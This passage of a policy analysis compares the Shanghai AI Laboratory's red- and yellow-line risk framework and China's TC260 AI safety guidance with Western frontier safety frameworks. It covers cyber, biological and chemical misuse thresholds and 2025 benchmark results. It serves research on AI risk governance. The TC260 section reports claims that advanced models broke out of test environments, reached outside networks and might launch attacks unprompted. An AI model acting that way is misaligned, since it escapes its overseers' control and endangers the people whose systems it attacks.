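| Red | The model has crossed an intolerable threshold | Suspend development, deployment or both until the safeguards are adequate |

The red zone is the framework's equivalent of the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot control. But the choice between suspending development, deployment or both matters, because a developer that suspended only deployment could go on training a more dangerous model and would still hold weights that somebody might steal.

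Tse and colleagues describe the red zone in milder terms, as calling for "extraordinary measures such as development and deployment restrictions", which can be much less than a suspension. But the same document says that a developer should suspend or postpone the release of any open-weight model that crosses a red line, so the milder wording probably doesn't reflect a softer position.

A harder problem is that the red lines are defined as outcomes. A developer has to predict from tests of a model's abilities whether it could cause a catastrophe, and the red line is only as precise as that prediction. The laboratory's 2025 report uses "red line" sometimes for the unacceptable outcome and sometimes for a threshold that a model can cross.

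The yellow-zone safeguards depend on the developer running the model on its own computers, so they fail once it publishes the weights. Tse and colleagues think this is where open-weight models depart most sharply from version 2.0. This is a large gap for a framework written in China, because so many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### The cyber, biological and chemical lines

Version 1.0 set thresholds for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception and several forms of loss of control. The tests the laboratory ran against those thresholds in 2025 give a fair idea of which abilities it was worried about.

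The researchers tested cyber offence with two kinds of task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, the model has to get into a server and find hidden text. In the autonomous attack exercise, it has to analyse a vulnerability and produce working attack code without help. The second task is closer to catastrophic misuse, because a model that can complete every step lets an attacker work faster and with less skill.

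For biological threats, the researchers tested whether models could find errors in laboratory procedures, an ability that could remove a technical barrier for someone trying to build a complex weapon. They also tested hazardous biological knowledge and reasoning, and whether the models refused inappropriate requests. For chemical threats they tested only knowledge, reasoning and refusal, yet the report gives a single conclusion for both hazards.

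In July 2025 the laboratory judged that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed the cyber yellow line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the biological and chemical one. Several Western companies were equally unsure that year whether their models could help someone build biological weapons. The biological yellow line may therefore be roughly as high as the first Western thresholds, although the tests and models differed.

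Version 2.0 keeps the two kinds of line and sets red lines for five areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical safety risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The most relevant change for weapons is that biological and chemical risks are now separate. This makes sense because the bottlenecks differ. A pathogen can spread from person to person after a small release, whereas a chemical attacker generally needs enough material to harm each victim directly. Judging the two risks together can also make it easy to miss a model that is dangerous in only one field.

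The persuasion category also changed. The 2025 report called it "persuasion and manipulation" and put most of the tested models in the yellow zone. An early warning that nearly every model triggers doesn't much help a developer decide what to release. The 2026 category's title includes "large-scale" and "harmful", which suggests a narrower target.

Radiological and nuclear misuse are not among the areas tested under version 1.0 or the five areas with red lines in version 2.0. The general category of misuse is broad enough to include a radiological attack, but a developer following the framework would have no specific red line to test against. The American companies OpenAI and Meta also leave out both hazards. "CBRN" is too broad a label for the Shanghai framework, which covers biological, chemical and cyber risks.

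### A cyber example

Suppose a Chinese developer is about to offer a new model through its own website. The model is very good at programming, and the developer worries that a criminal gang could use it to shut down a regional hospital network.

At the identification stage, this is a misuse risk because the danger comes from the gang rather than from the model's own goals. The red line would be the unacceptable outcome, a prolonged shutdown of hospitals. The yellow line would be a scenario that leads towards it, such as a moderately skilled gang using the model to carry out most of an intrusion.

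The developer then works through E-T-C. The environment is a public service. Anyone can register, which increases the risk, but the developer can see how people use it, which reduces the risk. The threat source is a gang with money and some technical skill. The important capability is linking many steps of an attack without human help, since a gang that already knows the individual steps may lack the staff to carry them all out.

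The developer removes the model's safeguards and tests whether it can attack simulated networks. If the model succeeds against a poorly defended network but fails against a well-defended one, the developer might reasonably conclude that the model has crossed the yellow line but not the red one. It would then restrict the most powerful security functions to customers whose identity it had checked, block clearly malicious requests and watch for signs of an attack in progress. A review board would decide whether those measures were good enough.

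If the company published the weights, the gang could run the model privately and remove its refusals, and the company's monitoring would not help. Under E-T-C, the model's capability would be the same but its environment would be worse, so the company might need to keep the model behind a controlled service.

### A biological example

If the concern is a lone attacker with an ordinary science education who wants to produce a known pathogen, the red line would be a biological attack that causes mass harm. The yellow line would be a scenario in which the model helps the attacker overcome an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them.

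The environment is again a public chat service, but the threat source is much less skilled than the gang, so the analyst has to look for different bottlenecks. General facts about the pathogen may already be easy to find. Practical advice on why an experiment failed is harder to get without an experienced colleague, so a test of troubleshooting is a better measure of the danger than a test of recall.

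The developer will probably find the result harder to interpret than in the cyber case, where it can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether the attack works. It cannot responsibly let a volunteer make a weapon, so it has to rely on substitutes such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. A good score shows that the model has relevant knowledge, but not that a novice could use that knowledge to make a weapon.

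If a model knows the answer but refuses to give it, the developer should record the knowledge as enabling capability and, separately, the refusal as a safeguard. Averaging the two into one safety score would make the model look less dangerous than it is. This would be especially misleading for an open-weight model, since users can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge.

When the evidence about a model's risks is inconclusive, the developer has to decide how to handle the uncertainty. Shanghai AI Laboratory found the evidence on biological and chemical risks inconclusive in 2025, and concluded that stronger claims would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Until better evidence is available, a cautious company would apply the yellow-zone safeguards, while a less cautious one could keep the model in the green zone.

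### How the thresholds compare with Western ones

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports an emerging consensus that developers' frameworks should cover all four CBRN hazards and advanced cyber threats. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes more specific agreement on biology, with a shared concern about models that significantly help non-experts create biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

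The companies express their thresholds in different ways. The entries below use OpenAI's April 2025 version and Anthropic's May 2025 version, which Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) also used for its comparison in November 2025. Google DeepMind's levels are from September 2025. Any of the three may have changed its levels since.

| Framework | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse |
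|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework | Yellow: a scenario that could lead to an unacceptable outcome. Red: the unacceptable outcome | The same two lines, applied to cyber offence |
| OpenAI | High: meaningful help for a novice making a known threat. Critical: enabling an expert to make a highly dangerous new threat, or carrying out the whole process without human help | High: removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
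| Anthropic | Lower level: significant help for people with a basic technical background. Higher level: substantial help for a moderately resourced state programme | No formal threshold, but a commitment to study the risk |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm |
| Meta | Enough help towards a threat scenario that ends in a catastrophic outcome | The same approach, applied to cybersecurity outcomes |

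These descriptions show how each organisation defines its thresholds, but not which one would tolerate the most danger, because "severe", "meaningful" and "unacceptable" are open to very different interpretations.

The Shanghai framework is closest to Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which first defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and then derives thresholds from them. The Shanghai framework also starts from an outcome and works back to the scenarios that could produce it.

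Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses a similar method but works in the opposite direction. It identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, then defines each critical level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. That minimum set is close to what the Shanghai framework calls bottleneck capabilities. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes a similar practice elsewhere in the Western industry, where several firms map the routes from an AI ability to a cyber disaster and use the maps to design tests.

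OpenAI's two levels look a lot like the yellow and red zones, since the second brings stricter requirements than the first. But OpenAI's definitions give a tester much more detail about what to look for. They specify a novice or an expert, a known or new threat, and the kind of target a cyberattack has to defeat. E-T-C requires analysts to consider the attacker and the setting but leaves more of the details to them. This makes the Shanghai framework a more adaptable but vaguer general method than OpenAI's.

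Unlike Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the Shanghai framework had a formal cyber threshold, which made it stricter in that respect. Its red zone, which triggers a suspension, also applies to every area that has a red line. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clearly ahead of it on nuclear and radiological weapons.

Another important difference is that OpenAI restricts its framework to harms that are "net new" compared with its 2021 baseline, a criterion that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces in full. The definitions of E, T and C contain no such comparison. Taken alone, they could be stricter than OpenAI's rule, since a model could cross a line even if the attacker could get the same help elsewhere.

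For open-weight releases, however, Tse and colleagues recommend comparing a model with existing tools, including rivals' proprietary models, and treat the added risk as minimal if the same help is already cheap and accessible. Developers can't make that argument under OpenAI's fixed baseline. If each developer justifies a release by pointing to the previous one, the total risk could reach a dangerous level even though no single model adds much. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

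### What the Shanghai authors borrowed

The paper on the AI-45° law explicitly acknowledges Anthropic's influence. The laboratory also cited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when it introduced frontier risks in its 2025 report. It ran some of its tests with Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's free evaluation software. The idea that more dangerous abilities should trigger stronger safeguards almost certainly came from the Western frameworks.

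Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework also uses the phrase "harmful manipulation", where the laboratory's 2025 report had only "manipulation". The longer phrase is the title of a misuse category in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. This single change in wording is only weak evidence that the Chinese authors were following Western revisions.

Other parts of the framework are harder to trace. It has a separate domain for systemic risks, which the Western company policies mostly leave aside because no single developer can control them. Its yellow line also differs from a single capability threshold because it formally triggers action as a model approaches a dangerous level. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework now has "Tracked Capability Levels" alongside its critical ones, and the name suggests a similar purpose. By 2026 both sides seem to have wanted more warning before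 a model reached the most serious level.

### The framework binds no company

The most important objection is that Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI cannot delay a model made by Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, whereas OpenAI can delay its own model because its own framework requires it. The two organizations give up nothing by setting a strict red line if somebody else makes the products, so their framework is much weaker evidence of how Chinese companies behave than a company's own policy would be.

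The record after version 1.0 supports the objection. When the Future of Life Institute compared developers four months later, it listed a safety framework for each of five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, counts the laboratory's framework as a sign of progress but points out that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul Commitments had fulfilled them. Any of those companies could have easily met the main requirement by adopting the Shanghai framework as its own.

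The laboratory could at least have held its own models to the framework. It releases the open-weight Intern series, but none of the 18 models in its 2025 report came from that series. It may have had a good reason, since it was looking for risks at the frontier and its own models were not the most capable available. Still, applying the red and yellow lines to a model it was about to release would have been more convincing than applying them to other developers' models.

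A framework can influence companies without binding them. This one gives Chinese developers a worked-out method in Chinese, from institutions they already deal with. Outsiders can also use it to assess those developers' models without their cooperation. The laboratory tested models from Alibaba and DeepSeek in 2025, and Liu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026. Developers elsewhere also started with voluntary documents, some of which later became the model for legal requirements.

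There is some evidence of adoption, almost all of it from one company, Z.ai. Z.ai co-wrote the open-weight companion, which uses the red and yellow lines from version 2.0, and three of the companion's eight named contributors are Z.ai employees. This goes further than signing a general pledge, because under the companion a developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line in cyber offence or biological risk.

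But the companion makes recommendations to developers in general. Z.ai does not promise in it to classify each new model, publish the classification or let anybody else check it. The companion cites Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice, but does not give the zone in which the company placed the model. That release began in August 2026, a month after version 2.0 and three months before the companion, so the framework could have influenced it. It is just as possible that Z.ai made its decision first and that the companion uses it as a convenient illustration.

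A Tsinghua University page for Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, claims more broadly that the laboratory's 2025 report was "Adopted by international AI safety institutions" but does not name any. Even if the claim is right, use by a testing institute would show that evaluators find the method helpful, not that a developer had ever held back a model because of it.

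## What Chinese state guidance says about weapons and cyber misuse

The Chinese state named weapons as an AI risk before Chinese industry did. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, listed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the dangers of AI in September 2024, three months before the AIIA Commitments, which name no weapon, and ten months before the Shanghai framework. So a Chinese company that mentions biological weapons in a safety document may be following either state guidance or OpenAI's example.

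TC260 has published a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since then, during China's national cybersecurity week. The framework isn't binding. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the 2026 version as a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee companies. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare the 2025 version to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI risk framework, but they expect Chinese officials to turn theirs into binding standards much faster. Developers that ignore the framework now may therefore fall short of what inspectors require later.

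### Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) covers weapons under the "misuse of dual-use items and technologies". The committee warns that AI could greatly reduce the ability that non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The warning describes uplift without using the term and, like OpenAI's High threshold, concerns novices. But the committee doesn't say how much help would be too much.

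The list resembles CBRN but includes missiles and leaves out radiological weapons. "Dual-use items" is a term from export control, and the same document tells developers who supply models abroad to comply with export controls. The list therefore probably comes from China's non-proliferation policy rather than from an AI company. This makes a framework's choice of hazards a rough clue to what influenced it. The Shanghai framework has red lines for biological and chemical risks but not for nuclear weapons or missiles, so its coverage is closer to OpenAI's and Meta's than to the state's.

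The 2024 version has three countermeasures that relate to weapons. Developers should keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training material. They should limit a service to what its users need and cut features that people might abuse. They should also get better at tracing how customers use a system, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction.

Only the first of these, data filtering, still works after a company publishes a model's weights. A user can strip out a model's refusals, but would have to train the model to add knowledge it never acquired. Data filtering should therefore appeal to a country whose leading developers publish their weights, but the committee doesn't present it as a defence against weapon-making. The table of risks and countermeasures at the end of the document pairs it with poisoned training data and data leaks. The table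 lists only service limits and end-use tracing as countermeasures to the misuse of dual-use technology. The committee may have been thinking of leaked secrets as much as of terrorists.

The 2025 version, TC260 framework 2.0, describes a different route to the same weapons. Sheehan and Singer report that the committee warned of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to them, and said that extremists and terrorists might acquire the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while answering and uses their contents in its reply. One of the countermeasures repeats the 2024 rule on training data almost word for word. That rule does little about retrieval, because the model fetches the dangerous document after its training has ended.

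Sheehan and Singer say the 2025 version evolved significantly on risks including CBRN misuse. That is fair for its explanation of how misuse might happen, but the first version, a year earlier, also included the weapons and the non-expert attacker. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* had already credited the first version with "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) builds on the two earlier versions, so it probably keeps a passage on weapons. On 10 September 2026, four days before version 3.0 was released, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from the combination of AI and biology. But the experts who explained the new version in state media talked mainly about AI agents, robots and testing.

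In its 2026 principles, the committee calls for the study of shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, in one clause of a very long sentence that also makes innovation the first priority. It doesn't define "catastrophic" there or say who should do the studying. In 2024, the committee promised timely measures against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and it has since added threats to human survival.

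China's official white paper on arms control is less thorough than the cybersecurity committee's guidance. It identifies the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals as an emerging risk but does not address other CBRN or cyber misuse of AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*.

### Cyberattack

In 2024 the committee listed cyberattacks under two categories of risk. Under risks in cyberspace, it included finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails. AI makes all of these easier, which lowers the threshold for an attack. Under dual-use technology, alongside nuclear weapons, it listed cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit flaws across a wide range of targets, and only this second entry amounts to catastrophic misuse.

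The countermeasures were weak. For cyberattack, the committee's table lists a mechanism to stop anyone interfering with the model while it runs, which protects the model but not the people attacked with its help. For cyber weapons, the committee proposed the same limits on service and tracing of end use as for biological weapons.

In 2025 the committee added that open-source models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 version the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but find its countermeasure unsatisfying. The committee calls for more assessment of how security flaws spread from open models into the products built on them, but that won't do much about criminals who retrain a model on purpose.

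By 2026, TC260's guidance had a separate section on cyber, which lists three risks. The first is that the ability to attack is spreading, because people can now use instructions in ordinary language to carry out complex attacks, or even to build and share autonomous cyber weapons. The second is that defence is falling behind, because protection based on fixed rules and known samples may fail against attacks that adapt. The third is that uneven AI development upsets the balance of cyber capabilities.

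The third risk is an attack that nobody ordered, which is loss of control rather than misuse. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) might form the intention to attack by itself while pursuing a legitimate goal, and break into a system without warning. The committee says advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks in research and testing, broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

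The remark about balance suggests that the drafters were worried about foreign models as well as Chinese ones. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was more direct in an article for the internet regulator's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported on the article the day after the framework came out. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, though he did not allege that anyone had used them against China. The first of his six AI risks was the threat to political and ideological security. A state with these concerns can take AI hacking very seriously and still ask little of its own developers.

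### Open weights in the 2026 version

The committee also states the main problem with open weights more clearly in 2026 than before. Users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and the developer can't repair every copy. UK AISI gives much the same reasons for treating publishing weights as irreversible. But in the same paragraph, the committee criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can't easily audit. It evidently doesn't see closing a model as a general solution.

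The framework does draw red lines for open models, according to the Chinese transcript of Wen's interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The interviewer described them as prohibited conduct in downloading and using the models, so they apply to users. In the Shanghai framework, by contrast, a red line can require the developer to suspend a release.

### How the committee grades risk

The 2024 version tells the authorities to classify and grade AI systems by their features, functions and uses, and to test them according to their level of risk. It also calls for the registration of systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", or that operate in particular industries. The committee gave no number for the threshold, but systems above it would need protection throughout their life, from design to maintenance. Because the threshold measures general power,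 it would not distinguish a model that is very good at writing poetry from one that is very knowledgeable about pathogens.

In 2025 the committee introduced three grading factors: the system's level of intelligence, its application and its scale of use. Ten days later it invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. Sheehan and Singer describe the scheme as high-level and somewhat bureaucratic, and it leaves regulators in each sector to adapt it. The 2026 version keeps the three factors and the appendix on grading principles, and adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

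These factors are better suited to grading risks in a hospital or a bank than the risk of catastrophic misuse. A medical chatbot with a hundred million users would rank higher on scale than a specialist biology model that a few hundred people download. That ranking is right if the worry is bad advice, but a biological attack needs only one of those few hundred people. A high score for intelligence might make up the difference, depending on whether the grader tests for knowledge of pathogens or for general reasoning.

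The table compares the three versions on the six points. The column for 3.0 draws on its principles, its descriptions of risk and its drafters' public comments.

| Does the TC260 framework... | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| name the hazard? | Yes: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and cyberattack | Yes, with more on terrorists and open models | Yes for cyberattack, in the most detail so far. Probably also for weapons |
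| set a threshold? | Only for registration, by general capacity and without a number | No. It grades by intelligence, application and scale | It grades by the same three factors |
| require tests before release? | In part. It advises regular safety tests but doesn't say which dangers to test for | In part. It calls for a safety assessment system | In part. Drafters describe self-assessment, outside checks and spot checks by regulators |
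| tie safeguards to the threshold? | Loosely, through registration | Loosely, through risk grades | Loosely. Measures should match the risk grade |
| include an undertaking to stop? | No. Providers may cut off a customer who misuses a service | Only an emergency shutdown for systems already running | Its principles promise "timely measures" without specifying a halt |
| require published results? | No. Developers write test reports, and providers publicise capabilities and limits | No clear duty | Not in the system its drafters describe |

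Chinese state guidance does at least as well as many Western companies on the first row but falls short on the second and fifth. OpenAI's framework describes the dangerous ability for testers and gives the company a reason to hold a model back. The TC260 framework lets a regulator sort systems into grades, but it doesn't specify what a developer should do with a finished model that could help a novice make a nerve agent.

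In the 2025 version, the committee suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations in which people might lose control of a system. This emergency shutdown differs from a duty to stop, since a circuit breaker switches off a system already running on the operator's computers. It can't prevent a release or disable copies that other people have downloaded.

### Tests for registering a public AI service

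Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have to file their models with the authorities, so the state could check for weapons misuse before launch. The requirements seem to focus on content. TC260 has published standards on creating a "clean" training dataset, with all sensitive political content removed, to accompany the regulator's generative AI rules, according to the China Media Project. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the first national AI security standards, published in final form in 2025, also concentrate on current harms rather than emerging frontier risks. Weapons misuse is therefore probably not tested separately, although a filter for illegal content may catch the crudest requests. The tests are also incomplete even for the risks they cover. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's data and technology support centre, said in September 2026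 that China urgently needed regular professional testing of safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

The state's other practical instruments have the same gap. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, to address concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. TC260's September 2025 guide to AI emergencies sorts and grades security incidents but doesn't explicitly address frontier risks. Concordia AI thinks the guide's reporting channels could eventually help in a catastrophe (*AI Safety in China #23*).

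Sheehan and Singer's prediction has only partly come true. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards within four months of the first framework, and standards on labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. The passages on weapons have been much slower to become binding requirements. Sheehan and Singer point out that political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules to date, and a developer with a limited compliance budget has reason to prioritise the parts of the guidance that are enforced.

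### Which ideas came first

Publication dates give a first indication of whether industry or the state leads, but an imperfect one, because drafts circulate for months and a ministry may be the first to publish an idea that a company suggested.

| Idea | First industry or research document | First state document | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons as a named risk | Shanghai framework, July 2025 | TC260 1.0, September 2024 | State |
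| AI that finds and exploits flaws automatically | Shanghai framework, July 2025 | TC260 1.0, September 2024 | State |
| Precautions for open models | AIIA Commitments, December 2024 | TC260 2.0, September 2025 | Industry |
| Thresholds for severe risk | Seoul Commitments, signed by Zhipu in May 2024 | No clear equivalent | Industry |
| A promise to hold back a model | Seoul Commitments, signed by Zhipu in May 2024 | No clear equivalent | Industry |

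The two rows without a state equivalent are also the two that came from abroad. Zhipu took both from the Seoul text, and Shanghai AI Laboratory built its yellow line on Anthropic's policy. Chinese companies and laboratories were ahead of the state on these points because they had borrowed them.

Singer traced the AIIA Commitments to the Seoul summit, partly because both include similar promises on transparency. But TC260's 2024 guidelines had asked for much the same disclosures three months before the Commitments. The guidelines tell providers to publicise the "capabilities, limitations, target users, and use cases" of their products, and to explain the scope of use in contracts or service agreements. The Commitments also mention service agreements, and both documents cover poisoned data and emergency plans. These parts of the Commitments are at least as likely to have come from a Chinese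 source as from the Seoul summit.

TC260's 2024 framework says that the authorities should guide industry associations to write "self-regulation conventions that exceed regulatory requirements" and set an example. The AIIA produced such a pledge before the end of the year. It went beyond the framework on open-source precautions but didn't mention weapons, which the framework addresses.

Singer has argued that the alliance's pledges also shape later regulation, citing its 2019 draft pledge as a precedent. Group standards are one plausible route. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, told state media that industry bodies can collect examples of good practice and develop group standards, some of which may become national standards. If the pattern holds, the red-teaming and "risk baselines" in the 2024 pledge should later appear in binding rules.

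The argument doesn't help much with weapons, however, because the AIIA pledge names none and the state had already published its own wording by then. It is also hard to call an AIIA pledge a signal from the industry when a ministry's think tank coordinates the drafting. The ministry may be testing a rule on volunteers before making it compulsory.

### Who contributes to the TC260 framework

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has guided work on the AI Safety Governance Framework, but the organisations drafting it have changed. The national computer emergency response centre organised the work on the 2025 version, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. For the 2026 version, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies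 and the regulator's data and technology support centre. Both announcements say that research institutes and companies took part, but don't name them.

Sheehan and Singer found that the contributors acknowledged in the 2025 version include leading research laboratories, universities, the state's most influential technical bodies, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Alibaba and Huawei had signed the AIIA Commitments the previous December but not the Seoul Commitments. The acknowledgements don't show who wrote which passage, so Huawei's engineers may not have worked on the paragraph about pathogens.

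In May 2026, TC260's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai to discuss 16 proposed national standards. More than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). With that many participants, most large Chinese developers probably have an employee who has commented on a state standard.

Some institutions work on both government guidance and industry commitments. CAICT manages the alliance behind the industry pledge. In the same month as the pledge, it also published *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a guide to risk management for AI companies that draws on international experience and Chinese industry practice. The report could reasonably be classed as either government or industry guidance.

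### Leading, following or writing together

The main evidence that companies act ahead of the state comes from Zhipu, now Z.ai. It accepted thresholds and a duty to stop in 2024, when no Chinese official document contained either. It delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, a month before TC260 published its section on the spread of cyberattack ability. But Zhipu is only one company, and the wider industry seems less willing to move first. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an article prompted by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model, reports that people in the Chinese industry were still focused mainly on existing problems such as chip restrictions, model filing and content compliance.

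There is better evidence that official documents follow signals from senior leaders. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping telling the World AI Conference in July 2026 that China needed "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". Two months later, TC260's principle on preventing loss of control listed the same four things in the same order and then, also like Xi, turned to preventing abuse and malicious use.

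The seventeen signers of the AIIA Commitments did not copy the committee on weapons, even though the state had published a suitable sentence three months earlier and had asked for pledges that went further than regulation. Perhaps they judged that the sentence was not an important signal, and the registration tests would have given them good reason to think so.

A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the evolution of official thinking largely to changes in the technology, but also to groups within China that raise an issue and gain some traction with the leadership. Some of these experts also talk to foreigners. In February 2026, Tsinghua University's security centre discussed the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals with the Brookings Institution in Munich, and the following month it published a report on the subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (鲁, 肖 and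 colleagues, 2026). An idea could pass from an American think tank to a Chinese professor, then into a leader's speech, a TC260 principle and a company's policy, in which case it would make little sense to ask whether the company was following the West or the state.

This is a serious objection to any neat division between industry and state in China. The state's guidance isn't purely domestic. Speaking to China Daily, a Chinese expert praised the 2025 version of the guidance as bringing the country further into line with international norms.

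But the documents differ more than one would expect if the same people had simply written them all. The committee names nuclear weapons and missiles, the industry pledge names no weapons, and the Shanghai framework has red lines that are missing from the other two. The institutions also sit under different agencies. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, while TC260's work on AI safety comes under the internet regulator. Shared experts can explain why an idea was available to all of these bodies, but not why each left out something different. A better explanation is that the documents have different consequences, since only a company that promised to observe a red line might have to cancel a product.

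## What Chinese institutions found when they tested models

Chinese researchers test models for weapons and cyber misuse much as Western researchers do, often with the same test questions. In their 2025 results, Chinese and American models had similar knowledge of dangerous biology and chemistry. The Chinese models generally refused harmful requests less often and were worse at carrying out a complete cyberattack. The researchers tested only models that were already public, so the results are weak evidence of what DeepSeek or Alibaba checked before release.

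### Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of July 2025

Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models to try out version 1.0 of its risk framework. Eight were Chinese, two from DeepSeek and six from Alibaba's Qwen family. The other ten were four Llama models from Meta, two models each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and Mistral. The laboratory tested no models from Zhipu, Moonshot or MiniMax, and it left out Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had already put under stronger safeguards because of its biological abilities. Its conclusions therefore don't cover the strongest models of the time.

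The laboratory used two benchmarks for cyber offence. One of them, CyBench, is a set of forty professional-level "capture the flag" challenges. The model worked in a sandbox with standard hacking tools and unrestricted internet access. It got one run at each challenge, with at most three guesses and 30 messages.

PACEbench, the laboratory's own benchmark, is closer to a real attack. Its first version had 15 scenarios:

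- nine with a single known vulnerability
- three with several machines, in two of which the model had to tell vulnerable machines from harmless ones
- one chain, where breaking into one machine opened the way to the next
- two with a firewall in front of the target

The model had five attempts at each scenario, and one success was enough.

| Model | CyBench (% solved) | PACEbench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
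| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.5 | 41.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 22.5 | 38.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.5 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Laboratory's yellow line | 40 | 50 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest CyBench score of all the models, but it scored less than a third as high as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on PACEbench. Solving CyBench's self-contained puzzles evidently takes different skills from PACEbench's tasks, which require finding the right machine on a network and using several tools in the right order. Every closed model beat every open one on PACEbench.

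No model did well in absolute terms. Nearly all the CyBench challenges that any model solved had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes. On PACEbench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B broke into the first machine in the chain, but no model reached the end. A few models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a properly configured one.

### Biology and chemistry

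The laboratory used two tests of practical troubleshooting in biology. In BioLP-Bench, the model has to find a deliberate mistake in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA consists of multiple-choice questions about how to fix a failed experiment.

The laboratory tested hazardous knowledge mainly with WMDP ("Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy"), which has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. To measure refusals, it used lists of harmful requests, including 600 on biology and 600 on chemistry from the SOSBench benchmark.

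| | BioLP-Bench (% correct) | ProtocolQA (% correct) | WMDP biology (% correct) | SOSBench biology (% refused) | SOSBench chemistry (% refused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9 | 76.9 | 86.3 | 50.4 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.4 | 48.1 | 84.4 | 12.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.9 | 63.0 | 83.4 | 19.0 | 41.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.3 | 73.2 | 87.1 | 95.6 | 93.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
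| OpenAI o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.8 | 87.7 | 74.8 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.0 | 69.4 | 85.2 | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Human experts | 38.4 | 79.0 | 60.5 | – | – |

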